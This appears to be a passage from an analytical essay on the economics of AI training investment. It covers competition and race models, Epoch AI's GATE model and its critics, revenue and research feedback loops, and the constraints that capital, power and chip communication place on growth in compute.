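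In this theory, new firms enter until none makes a profit, so sunk costs absorb all of the industry's operating profit. By contrast, Hao and Merrill's monopolist keeps at least 70 per cent of its operating profit. Once firms are competing on quality and their number has settled, doubling the market roughly doubles what each spends on quality. Developers would therefore spend more on training as AI revenue grew, even if most of that growth came from wider adoption rather than better models.

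Part of the theory fits AI well. Korinek and Vipra point out that xAI had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. They also observed in 2024 that leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* argues that competition is likely to push prices towards that cost in the long run, because models are similar and customers can easily switch. If so, developers would struggle to recover any of their training costs. But Anthropic's gross margin of 85 per cent shows that prices had not fallen that far by the first half of 2026, at least for a developer with a leading model and a shortage of chips.

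Being slightly ahead may matter a great deal in such a market. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) finds that a developer with a small lead in capability can take the whole market by setting a price just low enough to keep its rivals out. A developer might then spend heavily on a small improvement that customers barely value, because it would lose most of its sales if it fell behind.

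The market has so far become less concentrated as the cost of frontier training has risen. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. The index fell by 54 per cent between early 2023 and early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent. The four largest developers still had 81 per cent of the market, down from about 95 per cent. This decline doesn't contradict Sutton's theory, which sets only a minimum level of concentration, so a market that starts far above that level can become less concentrated.

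Rivalry doesn't always raise spending. In *Power Couple?* (2026), two developers choose their models' capability and then their prices. A small market may support only one of them, and a dominant developer that collects most of the profits has a stronger incentive to expand compute. *Underinvestment and Market Structure* shows that rivals can also each spend little on quality because they expect the others to respond to any increase with one of their own. This restraint breaks down when firms can easily copy each other's advances, so it seems unlikely to last in AI, where open models follow the best closed ones within months.

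### A larger budget, but not a faster-growing one

Rivalry affects the size of a training budget differently from its growth. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), each customer chooses one developer, and at equal prices a developer's market share is

K^θ / (sum of K^θ over all developers)

K measures the quality of a developer's model, and θ measures how strongly customers respond to quality. Suppose K is proportional to effective compute, θ is 0.6, and three equal developers share the market. If one doubles its compute, its share rises from 33 to 43 per cent, but if all three double their compute, their shares stay the same.

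Now suppose that better models also enlarge the market, so that the industry's operating profit rises by 0.3 per cent when all three developers raise effective compute by 1 per cent. Each developer contributes a third of this, or 0.1. A developer that raises its compute alone also gains market share, with an elasticity of 0.6 × 2/3, or 0.4. Its private elasticity is 0.1 + 0.4, or 0.5, so it should spend half of its operating profit on training. If the three developers could coordinate, each would spend 30 per cent of its operating profit.

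But the best budget still grows only 1.8-fold a year, as it would for a monopolist with an elasticity of 0.3. This is because each developer's budget is a constant share of its operating profit, and the industry's operating profit still grows as effective compute to the power of 0.3. Rivalry makes budgets larger, but it makes them grow faster only while it is intensifying. OpenAI's loss of market share suggests that rivalry was intensifying between 2023 and 2026, so some of the recent growth in spending may be temporary.

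This calculation combines the two theories in a way that neither paper does, and the value of θ is invented. But it shows why a developer's own returns can't justify the whole industry's spending, since the extra 0.4 is revenue taken from competitors.

### Racing for a prize

Economists have studied a more extreme version of this problem since the late 1970s in models of patent races, in which the first firm to make an invention takes the whole reward. Suppose three developers compete for a prize worth $90 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each does best by spending $20 billion when the other two do the same, so together they spend $60 billion. If all three spent only $10 billion, their chances would be the same and each would expect to keep $20 billion instead of $10 billion, but any one of them could then gain by spending more.

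In this example, each developer's return to extra spending exceeds the developers' joint return, because the prize is the same size however much they spend. Society's return may be higher than either. If the race produces a better model sooner, users gain as well, and their gains from generative AI already appear to exceed what they pay for it. Whether developers spend too much for society therefore depends on how much of the extra spending improves models in ways users value, and on any harm the race causes.

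Two papers from 2026 apply race models to AI and focus on that harm. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers each decide when to stop advancing their technology. A developer's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and each advance carries some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. A developer keeps advancing as long as the percentage gain in profit from a small advance exceeds the risk of disaster it brings.

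The paper's main example divides a prize between the developers according to their technology. Suppose a month's progress raises a developer's profit by 10 per cent multiplied by its rival's share of the market. When the two have equal shares, a month's progress raises profit by 5 per cent, so each continues until the risk of disaster reaches 5 per cent a month. A developer with 90 per cent of the market gains only 1 per cent and would stop much sooner. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each developer can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than a developer would stop if its rival's technology stood still. If developers find out too slowly, they may race until disaster occurs. The theory leaves out the cost of training, so it explains the incentive to keep advancing but can't be used to set a budget.

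Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies how three developers divide their compute between research and other uses as they race from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When racing, they put half of their compute into research and finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. Gan calculates that if development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest for the commercial prize accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk of catastrophe from racing. If the chance is 25 per cent, it accounts for 44 per cent. Both shares are averages over two methods of calculation.

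The contest explains so much partly because Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their compute into research, then chooses the strength of the contest to produce that result. At the resulting speed of development, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and each developer's bearing only part of the risk could together justify giving up a reduction of just 0.0075, so the contest has to account for the rest. The estimates of catastrophe risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and are not measurements.

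Gan's equations also imply that slowing the race substantially would require a very large cut in research compute. Halving the share of compute that goes to research delays the end of the race only from 18 to 22.1 months, because the stock of compute keeps doubling every six months and extra research compute has diminishing returns. Stretching the race to 69 months would mean cutting that share from 50 per cent to about 0.06 per cent. The theory leaves out the revenue developers could earn by using that compute to serve customers. Including it would give them a commercial reason to use less of their compute for research, but also more money to spend on the race.

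## What models of the whole economy predict about investment in compute

A developer's best training budget depends on what its customers will pay, but users and society also gain a lot that no developer can charge for. Economists who model the whole economy count those gains too, so they can estimate how much the world should invest in compute. In one such model, the right amount for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output.

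### How GATE turns investment into output

Epoch AI released the GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model in March 2025 with a technical paper, *GATE* (2025), and an interactive website. Epoch AI describes the model's core as a feedback loop in which investment buys compute, compute lets AI take over tasks that people do now, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more compute.

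The loop starts with spending on chips and research. Research into hardware improves only chips bought afterwards, while research into algorithms makes both existing and new chips more useful. About 30 per cent of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

Buying many chips quickly costs more per chip, because factories and suppliers can't expand at once. If x is a year's purchases as a multiple of the existing stock, the average cost per chip in *GATE* is the normal price multiplied by

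[(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χax)

The constants a and χ determine how steeply costs rise, and Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. If a is 1 and χ is 3, adding 10 per cent to the stock in a year makes each new chip about 10 per cent more expensive. Adding as many chips as already exist raises the price of each to 2.3 times the normal level, and adding three times that number raises it to 7 times.

Compute then determines what share of all tasks AI can do. Nothing changes until training compute C reaches a threshold C₁. From there the automated share f rises from its starting value f₀ to 100 per cent, which it reaches at C₂:

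f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₁) / log(C₂/C₁)

If AI already does 10 per cent of tasks, C₁ is 10^26 effective FLOP and C₂ is 10^36, then each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 9 per cent of all tasks. Automation therefore rises with the logarithm of compute, as the ECI does. Inference compute can replace some training compute, at a rate c between 1 and 2. This range assumes easier substitution than the evidence on reasoning models suggests.

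Finally, GATE converts automation into output. Chips not used for training run "digital workers", whose number equals the available inference compute divided by the compute each one needs. They work alongside people, and a shortage of work on one task limits the value of work on the others. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.6 by default. The table shows the largest factor by which automation could multiply the economy's effective labour if digital workers were unlimited. These figures follow from GATE's equations, but Epoch AI did not publish them.

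| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.6, displaced workers change tasks | σ = 0.6, they leave work | σ = 0.25, they change tasks | σ = 0.25, they leave work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times | 22 times | 2.2 times |

A σ of 0.25 fits the GitHub data on coding and releases. At that value, automating half of all work raises effective labour by only about a quarter if displaced workers don't find other tasks. With GATE's default settings, the same automation could multiply effective labour nearly sixfold.

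### An optimum of $25 trillion

In GATE, an imaginary planner, rather than companies or markets, divides world output between consumption, chips, AI research and other capital to maximise the lifetime welfare of a typical household. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), gave an initial share of 20 per cent, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI itself called unrealistic.

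Such a large investment could pay off because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If machines could do all their work at very little cost, reaching that point a year sooner would be worth up to $50 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a gain of that size ten years away is worth about $31 trillion today. Spending $25 trillion would therefore pay off if it brought full automation forward by about ten months.

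This argument doesn't require superlinear returns, or even much revenue today. In GATE, most early investment produces little output, and the planner makes it because full automation would be valuable later. Low current returns are therefore compatible with a very large optimal investment, but they don't confirm that the optimum is that large.

Actual spending is far lower than GATE's optimum of about $25 trillion for 2025. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion that year, about one sixty-sixth as much. Forecasters expected their capital expenditure to double in 2026, to about $760 billion, and it would have to keep doubling every year until about 2031 to reach $25 trillion. This comparison is rough, because the firms' spending includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI and leaves out everyone else's investment.

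### Objections to the model

With its default settings, GATE also predicts world growth of 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider this extremely unlikely. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. Benzell reasons that perhaps a quarter of all work could be automated without new physical equipment, and that growth above 20 per cent by 2027 would require automating all of that work almost immediately.

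Benzell and Fradkin object to the curve that links compute to automation, because nobody has good evidence for its shape. Users of the website can set the compute needed for full automation no higher than 10^41 FLOP, and Benzell found that even this most pessimistic setting produced 10 per cent growth in 2030. Since the model allows no scenario without a boom, its results aren't much evidence that a boom is coming.

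They also question using one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, however unrelated. Benzell would set it low, because a few indispensable tasks can hold back growth even if most tasks are easy to replace. In the labour table, when AI has automated half of all tasks and displaced workers move to other tasks, lowering the elasticity from 0.6 to 0.25 cuts the maximum gain from 5.8-fold to 2.5-fold.

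Two other objections concern what the planner leaves out. GATE assumes that software alone can replace people in physical work, so it omits the cost and delay of building robots. It also assumes that developers don't duplicate one another's training. Benzell would divide training compute by five to account for duplication among five leading developers. If training compute grows fivefold a year, this correction delays the projection by only one year.

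Benzell thinks GATE's most important limitation is how it models the world's saving and reinvestment. In the model, a planner chooses the saving rate that maximises one household's welfare. In practice, governments can change the rate by running deficits, and automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. Benzell would let users set the rate.

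Other assumptions in GATE are too conservative. AI in the model can invent only better chips and algorithms, although faster research in other fields could raise output a great deal. Potlogea and Ho also ran a version with several constraints that slow growth, including one that stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. In that version, world output still grew by 12 per cent a year once AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks.

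GATE's most reliable conclusion is that if a reachable amount of compute is enough to automate nearly all work, the gains are large compared with current investment. GATE assumes the condition is true, so it can't show how likely that is.

### Why investors might spend less than the planner

Uncertainty about automation is one reason actual spending is below the model's optimum, because it makes it worth waiting for evidence before buying chips that may prove unnecessary. When Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50 per cent chance that AI would never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks, and also lowered the perceived return on research, initial investment fell from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output. The two changes close about 40 per cent of the gap between the optimum and actual spending, but the optimum is still about $15 trillion.

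Investors also can't collect all the gains that the planner counts. Potlogea and Ho tested this by making AI research look a tenth as productive to the planner as it is, and initial investment barely changed. But their test applies only to research. The planner still counts the full benefit of every chip, including what a data centre's customers gain and its owner doesn't receive. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, Anthropic's share of the value was roughly 16 per cent. If developers collected that share of the $50 trillion that a year's progress towards full automation is worth to the world, they would receive $8 trillion before discounting. A $25 trillion investment would then have to bring automation forward by more than three years to pay for itself.

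Competition can instead lead to too much investment, since developers also spend to take customers from one another. Fradkin guesses that this effect is smaller than that of the gains investors fail to capture, and that the world therefore invests too little overall. That is plausible, but neither he nor Benzell measured the two effects.

GATE already includes adjustment costs, so they explain the difference only if they are higher than Epoch AI assumed. They may be higher, since a new chip factory takes roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, and Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts show how much a developer can pay for capacity it needs immediately. Potlogea and Ho add that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on unusually high profits. They don't claim to know which explanation matters most, and they acknowledge that investors may see flaws in the model that its makers have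 missed.

### When revenue pays for the next model

GATE's planner can invest a quarter of world output from the start, but companies can spend only what they earn and what investors will lend them. Their investment therefore depends heavily on whether each model brings in enough money to build a better one. Cunningham and colleagues represent this as a loop in which capability brings in revenue, revenue pays for training compute, and training compute improves capability.

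The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If spending on compute rises in proportion to revenue, that product equals the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute. This loop alone accelerates progress only if that elasticity is greater than 1, meaning that a 1% increase in compute raises revenue by more than 1%.

To see why, suppose a developer always spends a share s of its revenue R on adding to its training compute T:

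R = b × T^ε

growth rate of T = s × R / T = s × b × T^(ε−1)

When ε is below 1, revenue falls behind the stock of compute it has to enlarge, so growth slows down.

| Elasticity ε | Growth rate after compute has risen tenfold | After it has risen a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% of the original rate | 3% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 25% |
| 1.0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 1.6 times the original rate | 4 times |

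The AI Futures Project's relation between revenue and the ECI implies an elasticity of about 1, which is at the dividing line. Most estimates for the industry are lower.

A loop that is too weak to accelerate on its own can still multiply progress from other sources. As in Hao and Merrill's theory, an elasticity of 0.5 is enough for fast exponential growth in spending while chips and algorithms keep improving. If they stopped improving, growth would slow down at that elasticity but keep speeding up at an elasticity above 1.

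Developers get much of their money from investors. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing revenue with a developer's whole budget, which depends on how a more capable model changes investors' expectations. Investors' enthusiasm can therefore make this loop stronger than sales would justify for a few years, but the loop weakens again if sales then fall short.

### The research loop

Better models can also speed up the research that produces their successors. This creates a separate loop from algorithms to capability and back to algorithms, and it works even if a developer sells nothing. Cunningham and colleagues measure its strength as the product of three numbers:

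- the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point
- the number of ECI points that an e-fold improvement in algorithms adds

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the return to research is 1. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on the ECI. For the product to exceed 1, each additional ECI point has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's researchers would need to get about 15 per cent more done with the newer model.

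The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that research is not yet accelerating by itself, though the gain per point is probably rising.

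The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the return to research roughly doubles, but the ECI slope that fits past progress falls to about 4, and the threshold drops to 12 per cent. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of effort is achieving less and the threshold is higher.

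Any acceleration could also be brief. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that one's compute to zero would only double total efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broader ones that customers pay for. Models could become very good at speeding up their own training without becoming much more valuable to a hospital or a law firm.

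For a developer, the research loop adds a return that doesn't appear in sales. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. At a productivity gain of 9 per cent per point, a model three points better would make that research 30 per cent more productive, equivalent to another $2.9 billion of research every six months. If AI had only doubled productivity over the same 16 points, the benefit would be about $1.3 billion. A developer might therefore reasonably train a model whose sales wouldn't cover its cost, though the developer would lose part of this benefit if rivals copied the resulting discoveries.

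### Adding the loops together

The loops together may be strong enough to cause acceleration even if each is too weak alone. Cunningham and colleagues' full condition adds up the loops' strengths. Revenue contributes both by paying for larger training runs and by paying for experiments and AI assistants that improve algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues leave the estimation of this combined condition to future work, but their figures allow a rough calculation. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute makes up the other two thirds of research spending, the condition becomes

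research loop + ε × (1 + 2/3) > 1

Here ε is the elasticity of revenue with respect to effective compute. The table applies this to three estimates of how much AI has raised research productivity over 16 ECI points. The estimates of 1.4 and 2 times come from METR's survey of technical workers.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of research loop | Revenue elasticity needed for acceleration |
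|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 0.26 |

OpenAI's revenue growth implies an elasticity of 0.41 to 0.48, and Anthropic's implies 0.85 to 1. Taken at face value, these figures mean the loops could together be strong enough even though revenue alone grows no faster than compute.

These estimates probably shouldn't be taken at face value. The revenue estimates include growth that came from wider adoption or from rivals' customers. The productivity estimates come from people judging their own work, and faster engineering doesn't speed up research by the same amount. The economic loops also take longer, because a company has to collect the money, build the data centre and train the model before the next round begins. Still, the calculation shows that acceleration can sustain itself without superlinear revenue if AI also improves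 AI research.

### Chips that make chips

The strongest form of reinvestment removes customers altogether. In their essay for Epoch AI on training once and deploying many copies, Erdil and Besiroglu imagine an economy in which AI makes computer chips and uses all of them to make more. A fraction q of the chips is for training and the rest is for running copies of the model. If K is the number of chips and T is training compute, then

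dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

More chips produce more chips and also train a better model, which gets more out of each chip, so the growth rate of K rises over time. Falling prices don't matter here, because the AI produces the same good that the economy accumulates.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, training compute (T) accumulates gradually, so it grows more slowly than the number of chips (K). When c is 1, T eventually grows only as the square root of K, and each doubling of K raises the growth rate by about 41 per cent. They overstate this acceleration when they say informally that each doubling of K also doubles T, which would multiply the growth rate by 2^c, a rise of 100 per cent when c is 1. Solving their example, in which q is a half and K and T both start at 1, gives the following times.

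| Growth in the number of chips | Time taken (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 1.05 |
| From 2 to 4 | 0.65 |
| From 4 to 8 | 0.43 |
| From 8 to 16 | 0.30 |

The number of chips would become infinite after 3.14 units of time, so the equations must stop describing reality before then. They leave out wear, raw materials, factories and energy. They also require the trade-off between training and inference to hold over an unlimited range, which it doesn't.

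In GATE, by contrast, doubling the digital workers and machines at most doubles output, even after full automation, so growth tends to level off at a high rate. Both models predict a much faster-growing economy, but only the chip model does so through increasing returns. Very fast growth would therefore not by itself show that returns to compute are superlinear.

### The cautious forecasts

The economist Daron Acemoglu reaches a very different result in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2 per cent over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho. He multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the cost saving on that work. For example, if AI cut costs by 20 per cent on tasks that make up 5 per cent of GDP, output would rise by about 1 per cent.

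Acemoglu and Epoch AI disagree mainly about how much work AI will take over. Acemoglu's forecast covers a small share of tasks, so it can only produce a small gain. Epoch AI assumes in its GATE model that the share eventually reaches 100 per cent, which makes a huge gain almost inevitable. Acemoglu's estimate would be too low if agents came to do a much wider range of work than he assumes.

But if he is right, current spending is hard to justify. Two per cent of world output is about $2 trillion a year. If developers collected 16 per cent of that, they would earn about $330 billion a year by the end of the decade. That is less than half the capital expenditure forecast for five American companies in 2026.

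Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. The survey is strong evidence against GATE's default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027, but weaker evidence about the longer run, because GATE also predicts little effect until AI passes the threshold for automating more tasks.

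### Money, power and chips

Even if the returns are high, investment can't keep growing much faster than the economy. If annual spending started at $760 billion and doubled each year, it would exceed today's world output in a little over seven years. Well before that, developers would have to persuade investors to give up other projects, or persuade households to consume less. The growth could end much sooner if disappointing revenue leads to the sharp cuts that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of.

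Electricity shortages and local opposition could also slow construction. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects cancelled over the last three years were worth $85 billion, about a ninth of what the five largest technology firms are forecast to spend in 2026. Opposition has therefore probably delayed more computing capacity than it has prevented.

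A technical limit may matter more for the largest training runs. Chips training the same model have to exchange data, and adding chips eventually stops making the run faster. *GATE* cites an estimate that this will severely limit training between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. By Benzell's account, the largest runs in 2025 were approaching 10^27 FLOP, and GATE's default requirement for full automation is 10^36 effective FLOP. If raw compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the largest runs would meet that requirement in a little over eight years, using about 10^32 raw FLOP. That is about ten times the upper end of the estimated range, so unless engineers find a way around the limit, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve at least another tenfold.
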